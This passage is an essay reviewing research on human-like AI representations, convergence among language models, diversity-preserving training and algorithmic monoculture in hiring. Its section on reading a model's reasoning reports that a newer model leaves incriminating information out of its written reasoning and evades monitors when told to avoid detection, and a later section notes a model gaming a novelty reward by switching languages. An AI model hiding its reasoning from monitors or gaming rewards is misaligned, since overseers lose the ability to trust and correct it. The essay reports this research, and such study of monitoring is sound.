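Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, look to the brain for similar benefits. They hope for a kind of intelligence that people have experience dealing with. Their proposals include fine-tuning AI on recordings of brain activity, copying the way our senses cope with unexpected input, and eventually simulating whole brains. They admit that many of these ideas are at an early stage and that humans are an odd model of safety, given our wars and prejudices. They propose copying selectively, taking robust perception and the capacity to cooperate without the flaws. It is far from clear that these can be separated so easily, since the loyalty that lets people cooperate within a group also makes them hostile to outsiders.

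Attackers can make a vision model misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice, so a more human-like model might be harder to fool. In one large test of this idea, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) attacked 118 vision models and compared the results with scores for how human-like or brain-like each model was. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in resistance, and average similarity to human behaviour about 7 per cent, and that only for the weakest attack. Tests of how a model handles texture and shape predicted resistance much better. Making a model more human-like in general therefore seems a poor way to protect it, though making it more human-like in particular ways may help.

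### How researchers measure and train likeness

Most of the work on training human-like representations uses pictures. Researchers show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. The answer reveals which two they consider most alike. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people reject the starfish, while most vision models reject the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

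As with text embeddings, the similarity $S$ of two pictures comes from comparing the lists of numbers that a vision model produces for them. The three similarities in a set then give a probability for each choice:

$$P(\text{starfish is odd}) = \frac{e^{S_{\text{fox,cat}}}}{e^{S_{\text{fox,cat}}} + e^{S_{\text{fox,starfish}}} + e^{S_{\text{cat,starfish}}}}$$

If the similarity of fox and cat is 2 and the other two similarities are 0, the model picks the starfish as the odd one out with probability 0.79. If the similarity of fox and starfish is 1 and the other two are 0, it picks the cat with probability 0.58.

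Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used such choices to retrain models, in work that *Nature* published in 2025. They started with THINGS, a collection of millions of human choices of the odd one out among three pictures, covering 1,854 kinds of object. It contains so few pictures that a large model trained directly on it would fit them too closely and lose much of what it had learned before. The researchers therefore left an existing Google model unchanged and trained only a small layer on top, which stretched and rotated the lists of numbers that represent pictures until the model's choices resembled people's. They trained the layer on probabilities as well as single answers, so that the model's uncertainty would match people's. On new sets of three, the model agreed with the human choice 61.7 per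 cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing and a ceiling of 66.7 per cent set by disagreements among people.

This model became the teacher and sorted the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, into broad groups. The researchers then drew sets of three pictures, two from one group and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each choice. This gave them millions of imitation human judgements about a million pictures, far more than they could have collected from volunteers.

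Finally, they trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The penalty for a mismatch is

$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for choice $i$ and $q_i$ the student's. A teacher with the first set of similarities above and a student with the second would give a penalty of 0.78, which falls to zero as the student comes to match the teacher. A further penalty discouraged the students' parameters from moving far from their starting values, to protect what they had already learned.

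Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people to test the student models. The table shows how often models chose the same picture as most people, and how often a single person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Pictures to compare | Models before | Models after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
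| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The models improved most on broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, where they had been weakest. On these, the retrained models matched the majority better than a typical person did. Their answers also tended to be uncertain on the sets that people took longest to judge. Two Google models trained on language as well as pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models had before retraining, so training on text had not given them the missing structure.

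Retraining also made the models more useful. Given one labelled example of each category, they improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and test. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that models tend to get wrong and people get right. But the tests used categories that people had drawn up, such as breeds of pet and kinds of flower, which gives an advantage to a model that groups things as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that human judgement is full of contradictions, and that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable.

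### The U-shaped result

A partly human-like model may be worse than one that is hardly human-like at all. Sucholutsky and Griffiths derived this prediction by imagining that Alice can see a new object and Bob cannot. Alice tells Bob whether it is closer to one familiar object or to another, and Bob interprets her answers through his own sense of what is alike. If the two disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of such comparisons, each answer carries at most

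$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of information. At 10 per cent disagreement, an answer is worth about 0.53 bits. At 50 per cent it is worth nothing, because Bob might as well toss a coin. At 90 per cent it is worth 0.53 bits again, since Bob can reverse everything Alice tells him and be right nine times in ten. A learner should therefore need the fewest examples when its agreement with its teacher is either very high or very low.

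They then compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The most human-like models learned best from few examples, the least human-like came next, and those near the average did worst. The models ranked in the same order on sketches, paintings and misleading photographs. On the misleading photographs, by one measure of likeness, the five most human-like models were right 60 per cent of the time, the five least human-like 31 per cent and the middle five 10 per cent.

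Both sides can cite this result. The best models were human-like, but models could also do well without being human-like, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that a developer who cannot get a model very close to people may do better not to try. But the experiment is a looser test of the theory than it appears. The theory's worst case is agreement no better than chance, whereas the middle group in the data was close to the average of the 491 models. A model far below that average may still agree with people on more than half of all comparisons, and under the theory, it should then do worse than the middle group. A learner that succeeds by reversing every answer is also not the alien mind that advocates of difference hope for, because its concepts are human concepts in reverse.

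Muttenthaler and colleagues' experiment supports the upper end of the curve, because they changed the same models and saw them improve. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that other models tuned on human similarity judgements got better at counting objects and finding matching pictures, but that crude adjustments towards human judgements can harm performance. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, and models trained with more of the techniques that usually improve generalisation, matched human perception less well. Wynn and colleagues' theory of learning values predicts that error rises steadily as likeness to humans falls, with no recovery at the lowest levels. None of these later studies repeats the comparison between high, middle and low groups, so the evidence for the U-shape still comes mainly from one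 set of vision models.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models produce reasoning text in ordinary words that a person or another program can read, so it seems to offer the legibility that supporters of human-like AI want. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems.

A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that monitors could rely less on Astra's written reasoning than on that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and the company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. OpenAI also judged Astra better behaved overall. In a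 simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, the lower count is weaker evidence that Astra behaves better.

Writing as people do thus makes a model only weakly similar to them. A model can describe its reasoning in fluent English and still leave out what a supervisor most needs to know. Kambhampati's finding that a model did no worse with irrelevant reasoning text suggests that the words need not contribute to its performance at all. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading what it writes.

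### Which likenesses get in the way

People who want AI to stay different answer much of this by arguing that a system can share our concepts and still search differently. AlphaZero is the best example. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) showed that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the program's internal activity, although the program had never seen a human game. Yet AlphaZero examines far more positions than a grandmaster can, and it finds moves that grandmasters miss. In the chess study by Schut and colleagues, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), grandmasters could learn the program's unfamiliar ideas partly because they already had so much in common with it.

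Shared concepts and a good model of the user therefore need not conflict with useful differences between people and AI, and may be the only way for people to benefit from those differences. Some other differences are simply errors, such as a model identifying a fox as a starfish's closest relative, and correcting them loses nothing useful.

An adviser that always reaches our conclusions cannot correct them, but we may ignore good advice from one that often disagrees with us. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this tension by assuming that people keep their own answer when they feel sure. When they feel unsure, they follow the AI as often as it has agreed with them on the cases they felt sure about. Suppose that on the unsure cases a person alone is right half the time and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. If the AI agreed with the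 person on 95 per cent of the sure cases, the person's accuracy on the unsure ones would rise to 78.5 per cent. If it agreed on only 70 per cent, accuracy would rise to 71 per cent, even if every disagreement was justified.

Amin and colleagues propose using two AI systems, one trained to agree with people where they feel sure and another to help where they do not. This raises accuracy in their model of human behaviour, but the AI sometimes endorses a confident mistake to keep the person's trust, so a doctor who is sure but wrong gets no warning. An AI that explained its disagreements in familiar terms might keep that trust without endorsing mistakes. Their model can't be used to test whether this would work, because it assumes people never change an answer they are sure of.

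Training on the same human judgements can also make AI systems more alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues' student models organised pictures in different ways before training and much more similar ways afterwards. Similarly, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found that among 162 models, those that shared more features with other models also predicted human similarity judgements better. The human judgements used for training are usually pooled, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that an average over many people may represent none of them. Developers could instead train several models on the judgements of different groups, such as radiologists from different schools or speakers of different languages. Each model would then resemble some people while the models still differed from one another.

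## The case that training makes models alike

Most developers train models of similar design on similar text, then train them again to please similar raters, whose judgements they pool. Some researchers conclude that models will turn out alike unless someone prevents it.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 language models and separated two effects. A single model often repeats nearly the same answer, and models from different developers often give nearly the same answer as each other. These effects need different explanations, because a model could keep repeating an answer that no other model gives. Researchers know much more about why a model repeats itself than about why different developers' models give similar answers. The paper calls the cause of that similarity unclear, since companies keep their training details private.

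### Text, design, outputs and benchmarks

Overlapping training text is the most obvious possible cause of similarity between models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions, found that their errors were closely correlated, and listed shared text first among the possible reasons. All three developers train on large parts of the public internet, so their models learn from many of the same stories and assumptions. Sourati and colleagues add that next-word prediction favours common continuations over rare ones, which strengthens whatever is already dominant in the text.

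The cipher and counting tests support part of this argument, because models whose errors depend on what is common in the same text should share some weaknesses. But the three small models that Cheng and colleagues tested each favoured different alphabet shifts, although their training text probably overlapped a good deal.

Spiro also reports that, before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters overestimated and underestimated events in much the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87, and infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text. But the correlation rests on only five subject areas, and both sets of errors were calculated by subtracting the same outcomes from the forecasts. If unusually few of the predicted technologies happened to arrive, people and models would both seem to have overestimated technology. Overlapping training text is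 therefore a plausible cause, but Spiro says this study cannot separate it from the other possible causes.

Similar architecture may also make models alike, but the evidence for this is weaker. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that predict each token by weighing the tokens before it. Yet the mistakes of the vision networks ResNet-50 and CORnet-S matched closely even though their layouts were quite different. Both had learned from the same photographs, which suggests that the data mattered more than the design, though they belong to the same broad family of networks.

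There is causal evidence that training on other models' outputs can make models more alike. Developers train models this way because a model can write thousands of example answers for far less than people would charge. Vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained became more alike after learning from the same teacher model. Sourati and colleagues cite experiments in which variety fell when language models trained on machine-written text. These results don't show how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from such training, and outsiders can't easily find out.

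Shared benchmarks could plausibly make models more alike, but this has not yet been shown. Developers try candidate versions of a model on the same public tests and keep those that score well, so a weakness that no test covers can persist in every company's models. Many tests of open-ended writing also use a language model as the judge, so several developers may be selecting for answers that the same model scores highly. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each answer and found that such judges matched human ratings less well where people disagreed. Selecting models by these scores could remove answers that only some people like.

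### What reward training does to equally good answers

The evidence is strongest for post-training, because researchers can test a model before and after it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the ratings used in post-training cause much of the narrowing in models' answers. They tested Tulu 3, an openly published family of models, at different stages of training. They report that variety fell from 22.5 in the starting model to 5.3 after training on preferences between pairs of answers, on a scale where 100 means that answers have nothing in common.

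Their explanation starts from what reward training tries to achieve. A developer wants answers that score well but doesn't want the model to lose the fluent language it learned from text. Training therefore aims for the highest value of

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; b\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$, $p(y)$ is the probability after training, and $r(y)$ is the answer's reward. The second sum grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and $b$ sets the weight of this penalty. The sum has the same form as the penalty used to train the vision students to imitate their teacher.

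At the best balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. This means that $r(y) - b\log(p^*(y)/p_{\text{ref}}(y))$ must be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives the optimum:

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{b}\right)$$

In this formula, training doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers that earn the same reward. If the starting model has only two jokes about coffee, and tells one 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, the trained model will tell them in the same proportions as long as both earn the same reward.

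Now suppose that raters also favour typical text, meaning text that the starting model already finds probable. The reward becomes

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + a\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $a$ measures the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+a/b}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{b}\right)$$

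If $a/b$ is 4, each starting probability is raised to the fifth power. For the two jokes, 0.6 becomes 0.078 and 0.4 becomes 0.010, which rescale to 0.88 and 0.12 so that they add up to one. Training has turned a mild lean towards one joke into a strong one, though neither joke is better. More raters or a more accurate model of their preferences would not help, because the preferences themselves are biased.

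A real difference in quality can have the same effect as typicality bias. If $b$ is 0.05 and one joke really is better by just 0.1, training multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so an even split between the two jokes again becomes 0.88 and 0.12. Earlier work cited in *Verbalized Sampling* attributed the effect to this kind of amplification of majority preferences, and both causes could operate at once.

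### Do raters favour typical text?

Psychology gives some reason to expect raters to favor familiar text. People tend to like things more when they have seen them before, and they judge easy-to-read text to be truer. To test for this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The researchers then measured each answer's per-token probability under two models that had not been post-trained.

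Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of $a$ was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An advantage of one standard deviation in probability raised an answer's odds of being preferred by 42 to 47 per cent. In a second test on four collections of preferences, the preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. One of those collections used GPT-4's preferences rather than people's, so it isn't evidence about human psychology.

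Some of what the test counts as bias could be good judgement by the raters, because equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a clumsy one with the same facts, and the raters may have been rewarding its clarity.

Another problem is that the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, while the test used the average per token. If raters respond to the average, the exponent is $1 + a/(bT)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. With $a$ at 0.57 and $b$ at 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.06 for an answer of 100 tokens, which would barely sharpen the distribution. The test is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show that this bias is large enough to explain the collapse in Tulu 3. A more direct experiment would remove the bias from the ratings, train the model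 again and measure how much variety survived.

Other kinds of post-training need not have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) examined fine-tuning on example answers, which usually comes before reward training. Some models' answers were more varied than the examples they were meant to match, and fine-tuning could bring variety closer to the target whether it started too high or too low. According to the same paper, training on preferences does reduce variety, and collecting more preferences does not fix this.

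### From one narrow model to many similar ones

Mode collapse by itself makes a model repetitive. It makes different models alike only if they collapse onto the same answers, and the formula shows when this would happen.

Sharpening exaggerates each model's initial leaning, so it can make two models more alike or less alike. If a second model told the first coffee joke 55 per cent of the time and the second joke 45 per cent, the two models would tell the same joke 51 per cent of the time before reward training and 68 per cent after training with $a/b$ at 4. If the second model instead told the second joke 55 per cent of the time, the same training would cut their matches from 49 to 32 per cent.

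The theory therefore depends on shared training text as well as biased raters. Models trained on much the same internet text will probably favour many of the same answers, and reward training then turns a slight shared preference into a nearly fixed answer. This is a reasonable account of why different companies' models resemble each other, but one step is well supported and the other is only plausible.

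### Converging on the same world

A rival explanation is that models become alike because they are all getting better at representing the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of a deeper reality. A photograph of a dog on a beach and the words "a dog on a beach" are different kinds of data about the same scene. According to the hypothesis, a model that learns enough from either kind should represent dogs, beaches and everything else in much the same way. Huh and colleagues reported that models' representations became more similar as the models became more capable, even between image models and text models.

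Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score as more similar merely because they are larger. A larger model usually uses more numbers to describe each item. With $d$ numbers per item and $n$ items, the similarity that unrelated models show by chance grows with $d/n$ on measures that compare the whole set of items at once. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 chances at a high score, and comparing two 48-layer models gives 2,304.

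Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairings, so that the dog photograph might be paired with a caption about a teapot, and computing the similarity again. They repeated this many times to estimate how much similarity chance alone would produce, and counted only similarity above that level. Where a study reported the best match between layers, they also looked for the best match after each shuffle.

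Most of the convergence in the global measures then disappeared. Agreement about neighbours survived, meaning that models still tended to place the same items closest to a given item. When researchers compare the $k$ nearest items in a set of $n$, chance agreement is only $k/(n-1)$, whatever the size of the model. For ten neighbours out of 1,001 items, that is 1 per cent. The models still disagreed about how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues named their more modest claim, that models converge on neighbours, after Aristotle, Plato's student.

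Whether models converge globally remains an open question. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the way Gröger and colleagues corrected for the best match between layers can itself make global convergence disappear. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about what models are converging towards.

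*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that models may share a statistical picture of what generated their data, but that this would not prove a single reality lies behind it. People choose what to photograph and how to describe it, so two models could become alike by learning the same human habits of attention. This would be hard to distinguish from learning about the same world.

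If the hypothesis is even partly right, some convergence comes from models becoming more accurate. Two models that are each right on 70 of 100 items, with independent errors, will agree on 58. If both improve to 90, they will agree on 82, and nobody should want to make them less accurate just to restore the earlier disagreement.

Accuracy can't explain shared mistakes, though. In Spiro's study, the combined forecasts of a human community had an average squared error of 0.084, while the models' errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. The people could follow the news while a question was open, but the gap still suggests that the models shared some avoidable errors. Accuracy also can't explain why a model keeps telling the same joke about coffee, since a request for a joke has no single correct answer.

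### Asking for several answers at once

If training hides the variety in a model's answers without destroying it, a better request might bring it back. In verbalized sampling, the method that gave the paper its title, the user asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. Asking for five jokes produces a typical list, which contains several different jokes, instead of the single most typical joke. Asking for the probabilities is meant to make the model reproduce the spread of answers it learned from text.

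In one check, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to name US states and compared its answers with how often each state appeared in a large collection of web pages. On a measure where zero is a perfect match, its answers scored 0.542 when it was asked for one state at a time, 0.438 when asked for a list, and 0.139 when asked for a list with probabilities.

The table below shows the results for creative writing, averaged over models. The scores come from text embeddings and use the same scale as the Tulu 3 figures.

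| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for five answers without probabilities produced most of the gain, from about 60 per cent for stories to nearly 90 per cent for jokes. Human raters saw this pattern only for jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of jokes 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For poems the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the plain list produced only about a third of the gain. For stories they were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so the plain list produced almost none of it.

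*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found verbalized sampling no better than a plain list on another kind of task, giving up to 100 answers to simple questions with many valid answers. GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities when asked just to list them all, and 77.6 per cent with the original verbalized-sampling instructions. Whether the probabilities add anything to a list seems to depend on the task.

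The basic version of the method somewhat lowered the quality of the writing, especially for smaller models. For larger models, versions that had the model reason first or continue over several turns avoided this. Longer lists brought more variety but lower quality, and they take more time and computing than a single answer. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how often models refused harmful requests. Users still have to know about the method, and Jiang and colleagues want developers to preserve variety in training so that users don't need it.

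### Rewarding different answers

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training reward to include diversity as well as quality. It builds on a common method in which a model writes a group of answers to each request, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The paper's version, DARLING, adds a classifier that determines whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, and its final reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity.

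Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, each with a quality of 0.9. Two of them play on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two are unrelated to those or to each other. A reward for quality alone would be the same for all four. Under DARLING, each "bug" joke differs from only two of the other three, so its quality is multiplied by two-thirds, giving a reward of 0.6, while the unrelated jokes keep 0.9. Training then makes the "bug" jokes less common. Multiplication also protects quality, since the reward for a strange but bad joke with a quality of 0.2 can't exceed 0.2.

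The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in several ways. The table's first column gives the number of answers with different meanings. The other two give win rates on general requests and on creative writing, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Distinct answers | Wins, general | Wins, creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 5.28 | 31.9% | 7.1% |
| Quality reward | 2.08 | 48.7% | 61.1% |
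| Quality reward, without rescaling | 2.28 | 52.6% | 68.1% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% |

The quality reward cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, and DARLING prevented the loss. Li and colleagues also say that rewarding diversity improves quality. The third row weakens this claim, because DARLING also drops a step that rescales rewards within each group, and dropping that step alone accounted for over half of the gain in general requests and nearly all of it in creative writing. On a set of hard requests, DARLING scored slightly below the ordinary quality reward, 31.1 against 33.9 per cent, though the margins of error overlap. At worst, the extra variety seems to lower quality only slightly, as GPT-4o judges it.

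*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three other methods that intervene at different points: one trains on many valid answers to each request, another rewards novelty and surprise, and a third, DivPO, keeps rare answers if they are good. In Li and colleagues' comparison, DivPO preserved 4.34 distinct answers but won only 43.5 per cent of general requests, a lower rate than training on quality alone.

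### Staging a disagreement inside one model

A developer can also have one model play several characters who take different sides, or have it argue with itself before it answers. Sourati and colleagues review systems built from multiple personas and find that they can widen the range of ideas and vocabulary, but doubt that this range matches real human disagreement. When researchers ask a model to speak for a group, it often gives the group's average opinion or an outsider's stereotype of the group.

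Verbalized sampling may make such characters more realistic. Zhang and colleagues had models play people whom someone was trying to persuade to give to charity. With verbalized sampling, the characters resisted more and sometimes changed their minds, and their donations came closer to those of real participants. But every character draws on the same parameters, so although an argument between two personas can expose a slip by one of them, neither can supply a fact that the model never learned.

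### New reasoning or new wording

Sourati and colleagues suspect that much of the recovered variety is superficial, because work from 2023 found that post-training mainly changes the surface of a model's text. The embedding scores for poems and stories can't show whether this is true, since they rise when either wording or content changes, so tests with right answers are more useful.

Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on competition mathematics and measured its oracle accuracy, meaning how often at least one of its 128 attempts at a problem was correct. Averaged over four competitions, this was 53.4 per cent after ordinary reward training and 61.0 per cent after DARLING. Single-attempt accuracy was also higher after DARLING, at 26.9 per cent compared with 23.4 per cent after ordinary training. On the hardest competition, ordinary training raised single-attempt accuracy from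 1.3 to 7.1 per cent but left the 128-attempt figure at about 27 per cent, so it made the model more reliable without extending the range of problems it could solve. DARLING raised the 128-attempt figure to 39 per cent, which it could not have done if the model had only reworded the same failed solutions.

The researchers then replaced the classifier with a reward for unusual wording, which counted four-word runs that appeared in no other attempt. The model earned this reward through superficial changes, either switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on single attempts fell slightly below that of ordinary training.

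Verbalized sampling also produced some useful differences in content. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics problems by each method and then trained other models on them. One model's score fell from 40.7 to 34.5 per cent after training on problems from single requests, but rose to 42.1 with problems from lists and 45.5 with problems from lists with probabilities.

All these gains are in variety within one model. Suppose two companies' models both knew only the same coffee joke, and better training gave both the same ten. Their users would then hear the same joke only a tenth of the time, which is an improvement. But a team that consulted both models would still have only ten jokes to choose from, as many as it could have got from either one.

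## The case that markets make models alike, and the reply that competition rewards difference

Even if developers trained models that differed widely, their customers might all choose the same one. An employer or a bank has good reason to use the most accurate system it can buy, and so do its rivals. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when such choices leave everyone worse off. Some of them also point out that competition can encourage difference, because in many markets a seller earns more by offering something its rivals don't.

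### Two employers and one ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) provides the standard model. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the applicants, with mistakes independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes the applicant it ranks highest among those still available.

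Suppose there are three applicants. Two are good, worth 10 each to either firm, and the third is worth nothing. Neither method favors one good applicant over the other, so the two methods differ only in where they place the poor one.

| Place of the poor applicant | Recruiter | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 40% |
| Last | 50% | 50% |

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires first gets a good applicant 90 per cent of the time, so its hire is worth 9 on average. The other firm takes the second name on the same list, who is the poor applicant 40 per cent of the time, so its hire is worth 6 on average. Each firm is equally likely to go first and therefore expects 7.5.

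If both firms use recruiters, the first hire is worth only 8, but the second firm's recruiter ranks the applicants independently. In 20 per cent of cases the first firm has already hired the poor applicant, so the second is sure to hire a good one. Otherwise the second firm is left with the poor applicant and a good one, and its recruiter picks the poor one 35 per cent of the time (the 20 per cent of rankings that put the poor applicant first, plus half of the 30 per cent that put the poor applicant second). The second hire is therefore worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6.5, or 7.2, and each firm can expect 7.6 on average.

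The same reasoning gives a firm's expected result for every combination:

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 7.6 | 7.425 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 8.3 | 7.5 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 7.5 when they could have had 7.6. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey longer.

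They prove that this can happen whenever the rankings meet two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top name on either list is still better, on average, than the second name on that list. This makes a separate ranking useful to the firm that hires second. The second condition is that a firm does better when a less accurate rival hires before it, because such a rival leaves more good applicants behind. Even then, the loss arises only if the algorithm's advantage over the recruiters falls within a certain range. If the algorithm in the example put the poor applicant second only 30 per cent of the time and last 60 per cent, each firm would expect 8 and sharing would do no harm.

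Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. They always hold under the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order. They fail under the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place on the list by a new draw from the remaining applicants, weighted towards the better ones, so the second name on a shared list is as good as an independent judge's first choice. In one calculation with 15 applicants, a firm did better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an equally accurate one of its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show which kind of mistake real recruiters and algorithms make.

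### How large the loss can be

Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples show small losses. With three applicants and bell-shaped errors, sharing the algorithm left the firms about 4 per cent worse off in one case. With three firms and four applicants, each firm's expected payoff was 0.551 instead of 0.552. But if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the hire brings in, sharing the algorithm can turn the firms' total gain into a total loss.

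Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that when no hire has negative value, firms choosing for themselves achieve at least half of the best possible total value. This holds for any number of firms and algorithms, provided that each ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one.

The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement. In the best arrangement, a firm may hire people who actually went to a firm that hired earlier. If these people account for at least half of the best total, the firms together already have that half. Otherwise, most of the value lies in people who were still available when their firm's turn came. Firms could then have reached half the best total by switching, one at a time, to the methods they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants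 to switch, they must already be doing at least that well.

In the example above, the total is highest, at 15.725, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter. If both use the algorithm, the total is 15, about 5 per cent less. Half the best total is a worst case, and a labour market near it would be in serious trouble. The guarantee also weakens if the rankings are biased, for instance if every algorithm underrates people from the same schools.

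Firms that share a ranking may be able to avoid some of the loss by departing from it. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) assumes that firms already share an algorithm, and finds that total welfare can improve greatly when they consider what other firms will do instead of simply following the algorithm's recommendations. For example, a small firm that expects larger rivals to pursue the top ten candidates might do better to start with the eleventh.

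These losses arise in normal conditions, and a sudden change could add to them. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who compared lenders to farmers who all plant one crop. Lenders' methods of assessing credit had converged, and the methods failed together when the economy changed. The comparison is a warning, but it doesn't show how much harm the convergence caused, since a recession would have hurt lenders with very different methods too.

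### Who gains and who loses

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms in which applicants also have preferences. All firms want the same applicants but have rough estimates of how good each one is. In a monoculture, the firms share one estimate of each applicant; otherwise, each firm makes its own. Firms make offers to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoff settles at the level that fills every job.

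When 25 firms judge applicants independently, each applicant has 25 chances to be hired and needs only one to succeed, so the hiring threshold rises. As long as huge overestimates are rare enough, the highest of an applicant's many estimates separates strong applicants from weak ones almost perfectly. The firms together then hire nearly the best people available, even though each firm judges them badly. If the firms share one estimate, a single error can keep a strong applicant out of all of them.

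Sharing changes who finds work but not how many people do, because the number of jobs is fixed. Some strong applicants lose out to weaker ones with lucky estimates. In this model, those who clear the shared bar receive offers from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. A strong applicant therefore has a better chance of getting the job they most want but a worse chance of getting any job at all. Someone with savings might be more willing to take that risk than someone who urgently needs income.

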